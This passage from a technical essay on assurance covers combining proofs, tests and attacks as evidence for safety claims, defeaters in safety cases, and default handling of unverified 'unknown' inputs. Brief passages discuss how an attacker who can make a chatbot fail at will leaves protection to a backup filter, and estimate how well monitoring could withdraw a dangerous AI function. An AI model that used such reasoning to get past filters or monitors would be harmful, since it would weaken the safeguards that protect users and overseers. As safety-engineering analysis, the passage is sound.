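A developer can also support a single claim with both a proof and tests. Bloomfield and Littlewood, in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, compare this to the saying that two heads are better than one. If the doubts were independent, a proof and a test campaign that each left a 12% doubt about the claim would together leave 1.4%.

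Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, worked out when this is justified. They consider the claim that a safety system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. One argument for the claim is that the system passed thousands of tests, with a procedure called an *oracle* deciding whether each response was correct. The other is that a verifier proved the system correct against its written specification. Either the oracle or the specification may be wrong. They assume the worst case, in which every system passes the tests if the oracle is wrong and every system passes verification if the specification is wrong.

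In the most favorable worked example, each argument alone leaves a 12% doubt, and the two together leave 4.5%. This is a large improvement, but it is still about three times the 1.4% that multiplying the two doubts would give.

Even this result depends on the assumption that the oracle is right more often when the specification is wrong (71% of the time) than when the specification is right (38%). People usually derive the oracle from the specification, so one would expect the reverse. If the association is equally strong in the other direction, Littlewood and Wright's formula gives a combined doubt of about 9%. In another of their examples, where the two errors tend to occur together, verification alone leaves 12% doubt, testing alone leaves 7.4% and both leave 6.2%.

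In a more extreme comparison, the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong and the verifier itself makes no errors. The combined doubt is 0.022% if the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong. If the oracle is always wrong in those cases, the shared mistake raises the doubt to 9.8%, about 450 times as much.

The same thing can happen when a developer attacks a certified region. Suppose the developer has a 1% doubt about the certificate, and an attack able to find 90% of violations finds none. If the doubt is entirely about bugs in the verifier, it falls to about 0.1%. But if half of it is about whether the specification is right, and the attack uses that specification to decide what counts as a violation, the failed attack doesn't reduce that half, and the total doubt falls only to about 0.55%. Testers can avoid this by judging outputs against the original requirement,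 for example by having people look at the images.

Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the doubts from two arguments when the arguments are independent, then multiply the resulting confidence by their confidence in the independence. With doubts of 5% from testing and 10% from static analysis (checking a program's code without running it), the combined confidence is 99.5%. If they are only 90% sure that the arguments are independent, it drops to 89.5%, which is less than the 95% from testing alone. This happens because the formula assigns no confidence to arguments that overlap. They also give a more sensible lower limit for that case, the confidence from the stronger argument alone, which here is 95%.

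### When more good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright found that this lower limit can fail too. In one of their examples, an expert starts 80% confident in the claim. A successful verification alone raises this to 96.6%, and 10,006 clean tests alone raise it to 99.96%. With both, the expert is only 96.7% confident, which is lower than with the tests alone.

This happens because the expert did not expect the system to pass verification. If the specification is correct, the chance of a pass is about 1%, because few systems are perfect and the verifier almost never passes an imperfect one, whereas every system passes if the specification is wrong. A pass therefore raises the probability that the specification is wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%. When the specification is wrong, the oracle is nearly always wrong too, so the clean tests provide no evidence of safety.

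Tests without a failure can also lower confidence by themselves. In another example, 17,921 such tests reduce an expert's confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%, because the expert begins to suspect that the oracle would pass anything. Littlewood and Wright chose such numbers to find out what was possible. They doubt that some of the numbers match real experts' beliefs, and take no position on how often the effect occurs in practice.

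A certificate that comes more easily than expected is still worth checking, because a specification error like the mix-up of degrees and radians described earlier might let almost any network pass. The developer can run the same query on a network known to violate the requirement. If the verifier certifies that network too, there is an error in the specification or the verifier.

The paradox is less of a problem when the claim is that a system *never* fails. A perfect system passes every test and an imperfect one may fail some, so in Littlewood and Wright's model, tests that find no failures can't reduce confidence that the system is perfect, with or without a proof. A certificate is this kind of claim about its region, which is another reason to test certified regions.

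### The probability of perfection

Two imperfect systems often fail on the same difficult inputs, so multiplying their failure rates usually underestimates how often both fail. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, showed how to avoid this problem when one system is so simple that it may have no faults. They developed their method from the case of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands. A much simpler, hard-wired system can also shut down the reactor.

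Let p_A be the probability that the main system fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the backup is *imperfect*, meaning that it would fail on at least one possible demand. Littlewood and Rushby assume that an imperfect backup fails whenever the main system does. Since the backup is either perfect or not, whatever demand arrives, a failure of the main system on one particular demand doesn't change p_B. So both systems fail with probability at most

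p_A × p_B.

With p_A at 1 in 1,000 and p_B at 1 in 100, this is 1 in 100,000. In practice people have to estimate both numbers, and a single mistake, such as a misunderstood safety requirement, can undermine both systems. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for shared causes:

C + p_A × p_B.

They suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, which is also the limit British guidance recommends for such claims about nuclear systems. The total is then 2 in 100,000. If better engineering reduced p_A and p_B to 1 in 10,000 each, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be just over 1 in 100,000.

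An incident on an Airbus A340 in 2005 shows how a shared cause can defeat a backup. Two engines stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A fuel-control computer had sent the right commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarms unless both fuel-control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to a mistaken idea of how to tell whether a fuel-control computer was healthy. They recommend that monitors check properties close to the safety of the whole system, such as the fuel in each tank, rather than whether each component meets its own specification.

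Their formula could apply to a chatbot behind a simple, verified filter. Then p_A is how often the chatbot produces a forbidden output, and p_B is the chance that the filter has any gap. But the formula assumes random demands. An attacker who can make the chatbot fail at will raises p_A to 1, which leaves C + p_B, or about 1% with the numbers above. Protection then depends almost entirely on the filter being perfect.

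Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues describe in *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* how such claims can also be used to assess the chance that a single system never fails in its lifetime. A system that fails on 1 in 100,000 demands has less than a 0.01% chance of completing a million demands without failure, while a system with a 99% chance of being perfect has at least a 99% chance of doing so.

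### Looking for defeaters before calculating

A calculation is worth little if the argument behind it has a gap. The method in *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) therefore includes a systematic search for defeaters, and people assign probabilities only after they have dealt with the ones they found.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by what they attack:

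| Defeater | What it gives | Example for a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | A reason to think the claim is false | Someone finds a violation in the certified region |
| Undermining | A reason to distrust the evidence | The verifier has a bug |
| Undercutting | A reason why the claim may not follow from the evidence | The specification leaves out part of the requirement |

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) sorts objections to a claim into only two groups, reasons to believe the opposite and reasons to doubt the claim. This simpler division is often enough to decide what to do next. If there is good reason to believe the opposite, the developer has to change the system or withdraw the claim, while a doubt may call only for better evidence. An "unknown" is a reason to doubt any claim that covers the undecided inputs, but it doesn't affect narrower claims that exclude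 them.

Certificates are easier to challenge if the safety case separates the tool's output from the conclusion drawn from it. Bloomfield and Rushby treat these as two claims. For the digit classifier, the first would be that the verifier returned "safe" for a certain file and specification, and the second that the deployed classifier reads every image in X as a 7. The second follows from the first only under certain conditions, such as the file matching the deployed network. Bloomfield and Rushby record these conditions as a separate claim that needs its own support. Test results need the same treatment because, as Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues point out, testing may not support the claim people cite it for.

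Some doubts will remain, which Bloomfield and Rushby allow if each poses little risk and the total risk stays small. One of their examples is close to a verifier's "unknown": people have to review the questions a static analyzer can't decide, and they may make mistakes. They write that "10 might be OK, but not 100." Small risks can add up. If each of the 73 unknowns left by the better attack had an independent 4% chance of being unsafe, there would be a 95% chance that at least one was.

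*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater, with the reason for raising or dismissing it, the assumptions involved and the possible impact. Recording the reason matters most when a developer dismisses a defeater, because it lets reviewers check the developer's reasoning.

### Objections to numerical confidence

One objection is that the required confidence levels are out of reach. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* examined a small part of an argument that a model can't help with serious cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, its researchers needed to be 99.3% confident in each of seven components. They expected this to be very hard, particularly for judgments about the future, and a complete safety case would have many more components.

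Bloomfield and Rushby previously recommended the calculations behind this result, but now consider them too pessimistic for most arguments. The calculations treat every component as a separate way for the conclusion to fail, but two components may support the same point.

A more serious objection is that the formulas can give absurd results. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a review in which Graydon and Holloway studied 12 methods for calculating confidence and found implausible results from all of them. In one method, when confidence that a list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Some methods also gave high overall confidence when 19 of 20 supporting claims were strong and the other was very weak.

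Splitting a claim can also change the average confidence. Two claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but dividing the stronger one into ten claims, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. A developer could exploit this by adding many easy certificates to a safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived, since the division should follow from the system itself. Weighting claims by risk is a better defense, because the average stays at 72.5% if the ten new claims together keep the weight of the old one.

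Bloomfield and Rushby answer the other examples by checking the logic first. An argument with one very weak claim would fail that check, so nobody would calculate its average. This deals with obvious gaps, but it depends on reviewers noticing them, and a claim can be weaker than it looks.

Numbers can also make people overconfident. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers worried about how seals would perform in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk. *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to give an illusion of rigor. In surveys that Bloomfield and Rushby cite, few practitioners were very enthusiastic about such figures. But words can mislead too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure.

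Numbers are most useful for finding out which assumptions matter. The earlier calculation shows that if the certified part is untested, any doubt about the certificate above 1 in 2,300 outweighs the unknown part. It does not establish that the doubt is 1%, but a reader can act on the threshold without trusting any particular estimate.

### Writing each verdict into the case

A safety case should state each result as narrowly as the evidence requires, with enough detail for a reviewer to look for defeaters:

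| Result | What it supports | What to record with it |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | The analyzed model meets this specification on these inputs | Versions of the model and verifier, any independent check of the proof, share of use covered, tests inside the region |
| Counterexample | The specification is false | The input and output, who or what confirmed the violation, whether it lies in a certified region |
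| Unknown | Neither safety nor a violation | The inputs affected, the reason (loose bounds or lack of time), attacks tried, what the system will do with these inputs |
| Clean random tests | An upper limit on the failure rate for inputs of this kind | Number of independent trials, how the tester drew them, the judge's error rates |
| Failed attack | Some evidence against violations that this attack would find | Access, time, and success rates on systems known to be unsafe and known to be acceptable |

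A confirmed violation in a certified region means that either the verifier was wrong, or the model or specification it analyzed doesn't match what the attackers tested. Either problem could affect other certificates, so fixing the one bad input isn't enough. The developer should suspend every certificate that could have the same problem until somebody finds the cause. Littlewood and Rushby are stricter about a backup that is supposed to be perfect, and say that a single failure in its final testing means replacing the whole system.

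Developers rarely publish enough detail about tests and attacks. In nine documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials. Kaur proposes that when failures may be too rare for any feasible test to detect, the developer should say so and name the other evidence that supports the claim.

The default for unknowns should depend on which mistake is worse. Let L be how many times as bad it is to allow an unsafe case as to refuse a safe one. Kaur uses this ratio to decide whether to release a whole model, allowing release only if the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1/L. The same rule works for a group of unknowns. If 45 are unsafe and 70 are safe, allowing them all is 45L/70 times as bad as refusing them all, so the developer should refuse them if L is above about 1.6. The better attack leaves 3 unsafe cases and 70 safe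 ones, which raises the threshold to about 23.

If the classifier sorts mail, misreading a digit may be little worse than sending the envelope to a person, so the developer could reasonably allow the unknowns after a strong attack has failed. For serious harms, L is far higher, and the developer should restrict use by default. An image classifier can pass undecided images to a person, and an AI agent can ask for approval before taking an action that nobody has been able to verify.

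Restrictions also have drawbacks. Littlewood and Rushby point out that a reactor's backup system prevents harm only in a real emergency but can cause a needless shutdown at any time. Likewise, a restriction on unknowns applies whenever such an input arrives, and in this example most of those inputs are safe.

Monitoring can justify allowing some unknowns if it stops harm early enough. With L = 100 and the better attack, allowing the unknowns gives a loss of 300 and refusing them a loss of 70, so monitoring would have to prevent at least 77% of the harm, which is hard to achieve. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* considered a plan to take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The estimates were 48% for detecting new attacks within a day, 81% for then revising the safety case in time, and 56% for then removing the function in time. The plan needs all three steps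 to succeed, so its overall estimate is the product, about 22%; Bloomfield and Rushby confirm that multiplying is correct here. Monitoring also does not help against harm that is immediate and irreversible.

The developer can also keep searching, and which tool to improve depends on whether the system currently refuses or allows unknowns. If it refuses them, a better verifier helps most, because each new proof lets the system accept another safe case. Raising the verifier's success rate from 90% to 95% would halve the needless refusals, from 70 to 35. A better attack wouldn't change what the system does unless it found enough violations that the remaining unknowns were safe enough to allow. With L = 100, it would have to find about 99.8% of all violations. A better attack helps most when the system allows unknowns, because it exposes unsafe cases that are getting through.

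These comparisons assume that nobody is choosing inputs to cause harm. Attackers can keep searching after the developer's own attack has stopped, so even 3 unsafe cases among 73 may be enough for them. Where attackers are likely, the developer should refuse unknowns unless a successful attack would do little damage.
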